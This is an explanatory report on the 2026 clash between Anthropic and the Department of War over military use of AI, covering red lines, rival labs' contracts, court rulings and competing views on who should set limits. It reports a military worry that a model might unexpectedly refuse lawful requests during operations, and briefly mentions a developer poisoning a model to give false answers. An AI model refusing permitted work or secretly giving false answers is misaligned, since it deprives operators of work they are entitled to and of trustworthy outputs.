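# Competition between AI labs and shared limits on military use

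## The 2026 dispute over military use of AI models

The US military has used large language models since 2024. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and can summarise documents, write software, analyse images and carry out tasks with little supervision. The most capable models come from a few companies known as frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The labs compete for customers, staff and government contracts. They also set rules on how customers may use their models, and some have named red lines, which are uses they will not permit whatever the customer offers or threatens.

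In early 2026 the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) insisted on access to the labs' models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic kept two red lines, and the government cut ties with the company. Its rivals signed agreements, and OpenAI did so within hours, although it had declared the same two red lines. The episode is the main evidence on whether competing companies can keep common limits on military use. Interpreting it correctly requires distinguishing the commitments the labs share in words from those they share in practice.

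### What a lab supplies to a military

A lab supplies a general-purpose model, usually through another company's platform, and the customer decides what to connect it to. Claude, Anthropic's model, reached the Pentagon largely through Palantir, a contractor. Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, which the armed forces use to sort and analyse intelligence. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists the main uses as intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

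The most detailed public account of the arrangement comes from one of the two lawsuits that followed the dispute. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into operation. Once a model is in operation, Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model and put it through the same tests.

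Commercial customers get Claude with three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate software detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes stop it, and customers agree by contract to a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring software is much more limited. It gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for military work is also looser. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

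The importance of such a prohibition depends on the network. On unclassified systems, such as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, staff mostly do office work; a source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* expected them to make PowerPoint slides a little faster. Classified networks are used for intelligence and combat planning, and the supplier sees little or nothing of either. Axios' sources disagreed on whether Anthropic could tell how the Pentagon used Claude. One said that the company had visibility and was confident that the military followed its policy. Another doubted that it saw enough to be comfortable with every use, and the court record supports that doubt.

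### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the 2023 revision left this phrase unchanged, and that American diplomats have built their position at the United Nations around it.

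The phrase does not ban fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision on the attack, but the directive requires testing and approval. Developers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. They must also show that it will break off the attack, or request further input from an operator, if it cannot complete the attack within the time and area that its commander intended. For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development begins, and three must approve the weapon before it enters service. The officials at the first stage include the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who in 2026 was Emil Michael, also a negotiator with Anthropic.

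Semi-autonomous systems need no such review, and neither do operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting down incoming weapons. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department and so leaves out the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations abroad. Brianna Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a comment for the University of Oxford, stresses that the directive is policy and not statute. The department can therefore rewrite it without Congress, though Rosen describes the process as lengthy.

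A contract for all lawful purposes therefore allows the military to use a model in a fully autonomous weapon that has passed its tests and been approved. Anthropic's red line would have prohibited the use of Claude even in that weapon.

### From four contracts to an ultimatum

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). It said the contracts were for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The contract documents, which the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, state the military purpose more directly. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the labs agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance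 military decision making", with applications from "warfighting" to logistics.

Although four labs had contracts, only Claude was available on classified systems. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that it had been on a Palantir platform with clearance up to "secret" since late 2024. Michael later said that relying on one model was a mistake, regardless of which company made the model. At the time, the department had no complaint about Anthropic's restrictions. Rosen points out that it accepted them in the July contract. While they were in force, the department's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

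In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department of War told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a strategy memorandum giving officials 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the negotiations but kept two.

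The first red line was mass domestic surveillance, the large-scale collection or analysis of data on people inside the country without individual suspicion. Amodei argued that the law has fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can assemble millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. Since much of this is legal, a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it.

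The second was fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei objected to mainly because he judged current models too unreliable to power them. He supported the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, but Amodei said the department did not accept.

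Both limits were narrow. Rosen observes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's later one prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners. Anthropic also did not object to targeting support. Peter Asaro, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that a system that generates long target lists for a human to approve has in effect automated targeting, yet falls outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon.

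Officials answered that the military and the law should decide what the armed forces do with a tool, and that the restrictions had wide grey areas. They told Axios that it would be unworkable to argue individual cases with a supplier, before or after the fact. Michael's strongest example was a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, he testified, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. Anthropic maintained that it had never sought a role in operational decisions, and the US District Court found no evidence that the company had asked for any control beyond its usage policy. Still, a military customer would have reason to worry if an exception depended on a telephone call.

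The dispute worsened because of a raid on 3 January 2026, in which US special forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir, and an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir about it. The Pentagon said the executive had raised concerns about the operation, but Anthropic denied this and said the question signalled no disapproval of any particular operation. In court papers, the government described what seems to be the same exchange, without naming the raid, as Anthropic "questioning" the use of its technology, but did not specify whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Both sides accept that Amodei told the department before the end of February that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael named no step the company took to stop it.

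Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. Otherwise, the department would either declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and called the threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

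### The sanctions and the rival contracts

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. Congress wrote the relevant law with sabotage by adversaries in mind. Hegseth also barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

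The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, which would leave most customers unaffected. Negotiations were still under way, and that morning Michael had emailed Amodei new contract language, commenting, "I think we are very close here."

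The sides still disagree about why the talks turned into a sanction. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic had become a hostile supplier that might disable or alter its model during a war. The District Court rejected this on 27 August and found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. But judges of the federal appeals court in Washington said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September, their court upheld a parallel designation under a second statute.

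OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the evening of 27 February. Shortly before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that he shared Anthropic's red lines. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists both of those red lines and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit", but the contract permits "all lawful purposes". OpenAI argues that the red lines still hold because it runs the model in its own cloud, controls the technical safeguards and has staff with security clearance involved. The company asked the department to offer every lab the same terms, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

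Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic turned down the deal that OpenAI took. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same agreement. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked on 4 March, then apologised for its tone the next day. Part of the answer is in the contract, which rules out independent control of autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 leaves that to officials' approval.

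xAI had needed no such compromise to begin with. Before the deadline, a senior official told Axios that one lab was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and another source identified it as xAI. Google took longer and signed a classified agreement in the last days of April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced further agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI, a smaller developer. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms* counts seven companies in all, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had by then acquired xAI. All seven agreements permit "lawful operational use", and defence officials said that this gave them wide leeway, including for help with targeting. The Next Web concludes that none of the seven contains the restrictions that Anthropic wanted. That is too sweeping for OpenAI, whose published terms do restrict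 surveillance and autonomous weapons, though in weaker language.

Replacing Claude took longer than the six months Trump had allowed. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Yet sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese report (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). The Pentagon then confirmed that it had stopped using Claude. The department had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to a Korean report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

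### Where the labs stood in December 2026

Several labs can declare the same limit, but they share it in practice only if each would refuse a contract that permits the forbidden use and has some way of knowing if the customer broke the terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have declared two red lines in common. Anthropic met the first condition and lost its contract as a result, but it could not meet the second on classified networks. OpenAI claims to meet both, though outsiders cannot yet check the claim. There is little public evidence that Google and xAI have even declared a shared limit.

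The table shows the four labs' positions at the start of December. Anthropic's appeal was still open. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a 13 October request for a rehearing by the full court and shows the case continuing in mid-November.

| Lab | Limits in words | Terms with the Department of War | Position in early December 2026 |
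|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass domestic surveillance; no fully autonomous weapons | Refused "all lawful purposes"; the department cancelled its contracts | Out of the department's systems since October; one designation upheld on appeal, rehearing requested |
| OpenAI | The same two, and no high-stakes automated decisions | "All lawful purposes", with safeguards that OpenAI runs itself | Supplier for classified work; ChatGPT in use on Maven |
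| Google | Executives share some of the concerns, sources told Axios; the company declined to comment | "Lawful operational use", under a classified agreement of late April | Supplier for classified work; among the labs with which the department expanded its work |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | None reported in the talks | Accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level | Supplier for classified work; Grok in use on Maven |

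## The case for limits set by the companies

People who want the labs themselves to limit military use disagree about whether one lab can usefully do it alone. Supporters of joint refusal want the labs to reject the Department of War's terms together, so that the department cannot switch to another supplier. Anthropic instead acted on the view that a company should keep its own limits even if every rival accepts the terms.

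### Refusing together

In the week of Hegseth's deadline, Just Security, a website on national security law, published *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*. The piece argued for joint refusal and called on OpenAI, Google and xAI to side publicly with Anthropic.

The argument starts from the fact that only a few companies have frontier models. If one company refuses the military's terms and another accepts them, the military loses only the time it takes to switch and whatever advantage the first model had. If they all refuse, the military must either accept the companies' limits or do without frontier models. The labs therefore have leverage only while they act together.

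Just Security also argued that a lab that undercut Anthropic would discredit every lab's promises, including its own. The labs ask the public to trust them to control a dangerous technology. If a lab drops one commitment as soon as a large enough customer objects, the public has little reason to believe its others. The argument applies most strongly to OpenAI, which had said it shared Anthropic's two red lines. Google had deleted its pledge against weapons work a year earlier, and there are no reports that xAI asked for any limits in the talks, so both had less credibility to lose.

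The word "lawful" was also a concern, because what the law allows depends on statutes that change, interpretations that may be classified and the discretion of officials. A supplier cannot see most of this, and it cannot audit a model that runs inside a classified system. Just Security concluded that the clause appears to limit use but does not do so in practice.

Finally, the article warned that companies that enable serious harm face consequences long afterwards, and gave the example of Facebook's role in the ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. That example shows damage to a reputation more than legal liability. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), four rights groups raised legal liability in a court brief in March, arguing that the use of Claude in the war with Iran put Anthropic and its officers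 at risk of prosecution. Anthropic's two red lines were in force at the time, so if the groups are right, adopting the same lines would not have protected the other labs.

Critics answer that a company's refusal is futile if a rival will agree instead. xAI had already done so, in a deal that led Just Security to update its article on 25 February. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the best models are close to interchangeable. Users prefer the top model to a lower-ranked one only about six times out of ten. The department had also deployed dozens of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, so it would have had AI even if every large company had refused.

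Earlier experience supports the critics. Google let its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, expire in 2019 after staff protests. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* notes that Palantir then took over the work and that Maven grew from a contract worth a few million dollars into a programme worth billions. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, sees the language models inside today's Maven as replaceable components, according to The Jerusalem Post.

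Replacing Claude nevertheless proved difficult. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit in California, quotes press reports in which officials said that rival models were "just behind" in specialised government uses and said of Anthropic, "we need them and we need them now". The six-month phase-out was too short, even though another lab had already accepted the government's terms. The figure of six in ten measures which answers people prefer, not how long it takes to clear, test and connect a new model on a secret network.

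However, Anthropic kept supplying Claude during the changeover, so the department had the trouble of switching but kept the capability. A joint refusal would have disrupted it more. How much more depends on the gap between the labs' models and the best model the military could run without their consent. If commanders could manage with an open-weight model, the labs would have little to bargain with. The government could also respond by compelling the labs, as it had threatened to do to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act.

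### Declining all classified work

Just Security's point about auditing is also a problem for its own proposal, because a supplier that cannot tell whether the military is following the law cannot tell whether the military is keeping to a red line either. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations raised the same problem about Anthropic, telling Hendrix (2026), in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, that she did not understand how the company would monitor whether its software was being used for mass surveillance.

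In April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter urging their chief executive to reject all classified work "for now". Google was then negotiating a classified contract and, according to the letter's organisers, had proposed wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the organisers considered this wording unenforceable because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders to impose controls on its AI systems.

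Their argument depends on suppliers seeing little of what happens on classified networks, many of which are air-gapped (physically cut off from the internet and from the supplier). In the letter, quoted by The Next Web, the signatories wrote that without a refusal, "such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also worried about harms beyond the two red lines, according to Euronews' *Google employees urge CEO to reject 'inhumane' classified military AI use* (2026).

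On 28 February a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The American command was using Maven, which included Claude, to select targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said in June that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that he thought the military had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web points out that he could not know whether the military had obeyed that principle without knowing how it had used the models.

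The main drawback of declining is that it also rules out work that few people object to. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that language models have many "boring applications" for the military, such as processing documents, and some of that work is classified. Amodei thinks democracies need AI to defend themselves, so he would see giving up all of it as a serious loss. A less hesitant company may also take the work, as one did with Maven.

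The letter offers a limited answer to that precedent. It says that refusal is the only way to guarantee that Google "does not become associated with such harms". That can be true even if Palantir or xAI does the same work the next day. The claim is about Google's responsibility and gives no reason to expect fewer harms overall. To claim fewer harms, the signatories would need the other labs to refuse too, which brings them back to Just Security's argument.

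### Anthropic's reasons for holding out alone

Anthropic's two limits have different justifications. The limit on fully autonomous weapons is mainly a judgement about the product. In its complaint, Anthropic says it has neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. It adds that a language model samples its answer from a range of probable outputs, so the same prompt can give two different answers, and either may be wrong. In an interview hours after the sanctions, Amodei said an error in a weapon could mean shooting a civilian or firing on one's own side (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

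The company's limit is a second check, after the tests in Directive 3000.09, by people who know the model's weaknesses and do not report to the Secretary of War. One objection is that the limit adds nothing, because a weapon built on Claude should fail those tests if the model is as unreliable as Amodei believes. But the department can rewrite the directive, and its own officials judge whether a weapon has passed.

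Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column for the legal website Lawfare, supports Anthropic's lawsuit but finds the company's position unclear. He points out that Amodei wants to help develop autonomous weapons, so the objection is to current technology and "not a point of principle". That is only partly right, because Amodei also told CBS News that if one person or a small group could command ten million drones, no soldier would be able to refuse an order. Better models would not solve that problem and might make it worse. Anthropic has not said what oversight would satisfy it.

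The surveillance limit exists mainly because Amodei fears that Claude is too effective at surveillance. He told CBS News that analyzing purchased data in bulk was never useful before AI. Anthropic adds that an AI system can also spread mistakes about people on a large scale.

Military intelligence would have several ways to obtain data on Americans. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Hendrix that when the armed forces monitor foreign targets, they also collect the communications of Americans in contact with people abroad. Data brokers sell location and financial records in which Americans and foreigners are mixed. Duffy thought domestic surveillance was more a matter for the FBI or the National Security Agency than for the department, but Toh replied that the agency is part of the department.

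Defining the forbidden activity is harder. Wittes notes that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. Taken literally, it covers cameras at the Pentagon's doors and the study of disease records. He proposes limiting it to the covert acquisition of bulk data on Americans and excluding the analysis of data the government already holds. That definition would be much clearer, but it would leave out most of what Amodei wanted to prevent, because the government needs Claude, or something like it, to make sense of records rather than to buy them from a broker.

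Amodei also argued more generally that a private company may choose what it sells. Many of Anthropic's critics accept this. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes usage restrictions, such as those on use in certain countries or by children, as extremely common, and says that a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. Schneier on Security also defends the company's freedom to refuse, but points out that tanks and hand grenades do not come with ethical guardrails. When CBS News put it to Amodei that Boeing does not tell the air force what to do with its aircraft, he answered that generals understand aircraft well, but that AI is too new and changes too fast for them to know its limits. That answer supports the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit, because the disagreement over surveillance is about what the government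 ought to do.

The argument rests on freedom of contract, so it holds even if a rival is willing to supply what Anthropic will not. Amodei promised before the deadline to help the department move smoothly to another provider, and he told CBS News that he would have respected that choice. But the public is no safer if a rival supplies whatever Anthropic refuses to. Amodei answers that the limits are temporary. He agreed that it was "not tenable" for a company and the Pentagon to settle such questions in the long term, and said that Congress should do it. He argued that the labs see the technology's dangers first and have to draw a line until Congress acts.

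### Whether two limits are enough

Amodei estimated that Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the department wanted. He cited this to show that the company was being reasonable, but critics of military AI see it as the main weakness of the position. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon’s Claude Use in Iran* points out that Anthropic objected to possible future uses, not to anything the military was doing at the time. Wittes suspects that the weapons dispute involves no real cases, since the armed forces have no fully autonomous weapon they want Claude to run. Amodei likewise said that, to his knowledge, nobody in the military had ever run into either limit.

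Anthropic had consented to the military's use of Claude in selecting targets. The Maven system uses Claude and other tools to propose targets, rank them and match weapons to them. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April, according to The Next Web. That is an average of about 350 a day for more than five weeks.

The four groups behind the March brief say AI has cut the time between identifying a person as a target and killing them from days or weeks to seconds. They argue that at such speeds a human decision becomes a rubber stamp. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, warned that putting Claude into Maven could dilute human judgement, and asked of a list of a thousand targets, "are they the right targets?" The four groups also object that the surveillance limit protects Americans but not non-citizens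 living in the United States.

Amodei replies that a human makes the final decision, and that partly autonomous weapons are vital to the defence of democracies. A narrow limit also takes little away from the military, so the military has less reason to fight it and rivals have less to gain by dropping it. A ban on all targeting support would have ended the relationship with the military long before 2026.

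Still, the reply has to be consistent with Anthropic's reason for the weapons limit. If Claude is too unreliable to choose a target alone, some of the targets it proposes will be wrong, and the safeguard is the officer who checks them. An officer with an hour and access to the underlying intelligence may catch the mistake, but one with a few seconds probably will not, and the result is close to what the limit forbids. Whether the limit protects civilians therefore depends on how long reviewers have and how often they reject a proposal, and Anthropic has no access to either figure.

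### Whether the stand was about reputation

Schneier on Security calls Anthropic's stand "primarily posturing". If the leading models perform about equally well, a company needs another way to stand out, and being known as the trustworthy lab attracts consumers and business customers. The essay adds that Anthropic knew what to expect when it partnered with Palantir in 2024 and the Pentagon in 2025.

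The figures make this plausible. The Pentagon contract was small compared with the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February at a valuation of $380 billion, and about 80% of the company's revenue came from business customers, according to Scientific American. In its complaint, Anthropic calls its reputation for safety "critical to its continued success and growth".

Anthropic stood to lose more than the contract. In its complaint, it estimated that the sanctions put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk in the near term, and said that dozens of companies had contacted it, some to ask about their right to cancel. Hegseth had originally announced a much broader ban, on all commercial relations with military suppliers. Chatham House judged that such a ban would be "a death sentence", because Anthropic depends on companies such as Amazon and Nvidia. Amodei knew before he refused that a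 designation was likely, but not that Hegseth would announce it in such broad terms. By the evening of the announcement, he had told CBS News that the legal effect was small and that "we will be fine".

Limits that a company sets partly for commercial reasons can still be useful. If customers reward a company for keeping its promises, it has a commercial reason to keep them under pressure, and that reason may outlast the convictions of one chief executive. But customers can reward a company only for limits they know about, so a company that cares mainly about its reputation will defend a well-known limit and may give way on restrictions that few people have heard of.

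### What each position predicts

The labs never tried a joint refusal, so there is no direct evidence of how much leverage it would have given them. Just Security predicted that if they broke ranks, the Pentagon and other powerful customers would learn that safety limits are negotiable. The case against classified work is also difficult to test, because the military could break a contract without the public knowing, so the absence of known breaches supports neither side.

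| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint refusal | After rivals sign, the department and other large customers demand further concessions and get them; people stop believing the other safety promises of the labs that signed | Labs that signed obtain limits that the department cannot waive, and later customers do not press for more |
| Declining all classified work | Suppliers cannot say how the military uses their models, and contract terms do not help them find out | A supplier detects a forbidden use on a classified network and stops it, or an independent inspector can do so |
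| Holding out alone | Anthropic survives the loss of military work and keeps both limits; Congress acts before the forbidden uses become routine | Anthropic weakens a limit to win back contracts, or rivals supply the forbidden uses while Congress does nothing |

The objections also imply predictions. If refusal is futile, the military will replace any lab that refuses and offer the next one no better terms. If Anthropic acted for its reputation, it will keep its two famous limits while its less visible commitments weaken, and its resolve will depend on whether customers reward it.

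## The case for limits set by government, and for supplying with safeguards

A lab that joins others in refusing, declines classified work or holds out alone assumes that a supplier may restrict what an elected government does within the law. The Department of War disagrees. It holds that the law and the military's own policies set the limits, and that a company that sells to the armed forces accepts them. OpenAI and Google largely agree with the department about who has the authority, but they also argue that a careful lab does more good by supplying the military than by leaving the work to others.

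### Why the Pentagon rejects supplier limits

The department mainly argues that the limits should be set by people who answer to voters. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Emil Michael objected to putting the rules of the US military and government "in the hands of one private company". This objection would hold even if Anthropic's two limits were wise, because a lab with worse judgement could claim the same power to block lawful operations it dislikes, and voters cannot remove either lab's chief executive. Sam Altman of OpenAI agrees and, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives over officials who answer, at least in theory, to Congress and the voters.

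Michael wanted to treat AI like any other technology, with the department responsible for any unlawful use. He offered to acknowledge the existing surveillance laws and weapons policies in writing and invited Anthropic to join the department's AI ethics board. Beyond that, he said, "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Anthropic replied that the new wording came with legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

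The department also objected on practical grounds that commanders cannot negotiate individual uses with a vendor. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) added that Claude might unexpectedly block some uses. According to Ma's *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026), this fear took hold after Anthropic asked Palantir about the Maduro raid. Michael wondered, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight, leaving troops at risk. He also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to give false answers on purpose.

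This fear was partly justified, because the military depended on one model and had no ready replacement, although Anthropic could not switch Claude off or alter it once it was in operation, and the department tested each version before using it. An unexpected refusal was the more realistic danger, since a model can decline a request that no tester tried. But refusals come from training, so deleting two prohibitions from a contract would not have prevented them.

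The department then accepted more of this risk from OpenAI. OpenAI runs its model in its own cloud, behind software that can refuse prompts. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, Altman said OpenAI would turn the system off if the department broke the rules, but not because it disagreed with a lawful military decision. That promise suggests the department cared more about who had authority than whether a model might stop working.

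### The argument from competition with China

Michael would not rule out future uses in a contract because the United States has to be "prepared for what China is doing". The Department of War's January strategy memorandum (2026) describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It orders officials to make new models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does what people intend. An opinion article published by Fox News goes further and argues that the government should own its core military algorithms, just as it ran the project that built the atomic bomb.

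Anthropic accepts much of this. In Anthropic's statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. The disagreement is over whether the military needs the two forbidden uses to keep up.

The argument from rivalry with China has some force for autonomous weapons, because a weapon that needs a human decision before firing may lose to one that doesn't. Axios gives the example of a weapon that could stop a swarm of drones almost instantly but might, very rarely, fire on a civilian flight. The Pentagon says the military should weigh that risk. The argument is much weaker for surveillance of Americans.

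Turner, a researcher who resigned over Google's military contract, argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that even if the United States must adopt military AI quickly to compete with China, a lab could supply AI only for the uses that serve this purpose. The department could answer that neither side knows in advance which uses those will be.

### Designing around the supplier

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, treat a supplier's policies and updates as a dependency that a state should design around. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six parts of any decision that AI supports:

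- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model or reviewer handles each task
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes
- when the system refuses a request or passes it to a superior
- what records the system keeps
- who gives final approval

A human in the loop does not guarantee this control, they argue, because the supplier may have determined which options the human sees.

A supplier can influence military decisions without giving orders. It can build restrictions into the model or its terms of service, and an update may change the model's behaviour even if the supplier meant only to improve it. The supplier also has bargaining power because it could withdraw the model. The military may be unable to work out afterwards why a model withheld an answer. Over time, staff adapt their expectations to what the model will and will not do. Wei and Shu stress that none of this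 requires bad intent.

They propose making commercial models replaceable parts of a state-owned system. The state's software would record where data came from, choose a model for each task and convert the results into a common format. It would then apply the military's own restrictions and require an authorised person's approval before any action. If a model refused a task or a supplier withdrew, the software would send the task to another model or continue with reduced functions. Buyers would ask whether a mission could continue if any one supplier changed its policy.

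Wei and Shu's proposal is conceptual. They ran no experiments, and they keep the details of their underlying method, the Energetic Paradigm, secret. Replacing Claude took about seven months, so switching models at will may be harder than their design suggests. Still, the Pentagon is moving in this direction. Hegseth's memorandum requires systems with replaceable components. In May, after agreements with eight companies, Michael said that the department would "never again" depend on one model (Defense One, 2026).

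The paper does not support everything the department did. A state that can send a refused task to another model has little reason to punish the company whose model refused. Wei and Shu would also prohibit a model's output from directly triggering an attack. This rule is stricter than Directive 3000.09 and close to Anthropic's red line on weapons, except that the state would set it.

However, their design would leave a single lab's limit with almost no effect, because the software would choose another model. The military could not get around a limit shared by every lab's model unless it had a capable model of its own.

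### Whether the government has a right to buy

Authority over the actions of the armed forces does not automatically include authority over what a company sells. Anthropic has said that operational decisions belong to the military, and it offered to help the department move to another provider. Michael said that no company would remove software until the department had an alternative. That demand was narrower and more reasonable, and Anthropic's offer met it. The government can sometimes compel a company to supply it, but only under a law such as the Defense Production Act, which the department threatened to use but did not.

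*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the dispute as one over whether a company may withhold its service from uses that the state considers lawful. According to the paper, the government is drafting procurement rules that would make AI vendors grant it irrevocable rights to lawful use. A lab could presumably still decline to bid, so the rules would set the terms of a sale without requiring labs to sell.

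The supply chain risk designation went further by penalising a company that would not sell on the department's terms, though the federal appeals court in Washington upheld one version of it. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that even Altman called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

Altman thinks companies have some duty to help. In Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*, he calls it "bad for society" if companies stop working for the government because they dislike who is in charge. That is a reasonable objection to a partisan boycott, but Anthropic wanted to keep working for the same administration, with two exceptions.

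### Where the law has a gap

The department's position is most persuasive where the law already forbids the worst uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. But legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say that the analysis of purchased data that Amodei wanted to prevent is lawful and amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Both statements can be true if Parnell meant only surveillance that the law prohibits.

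The argument from democratic authority is weaker here because Congress has not considered and approved this use of AI. In April it was far from passing any limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Until Congress acts, officials decide how far the military use of AI extends.

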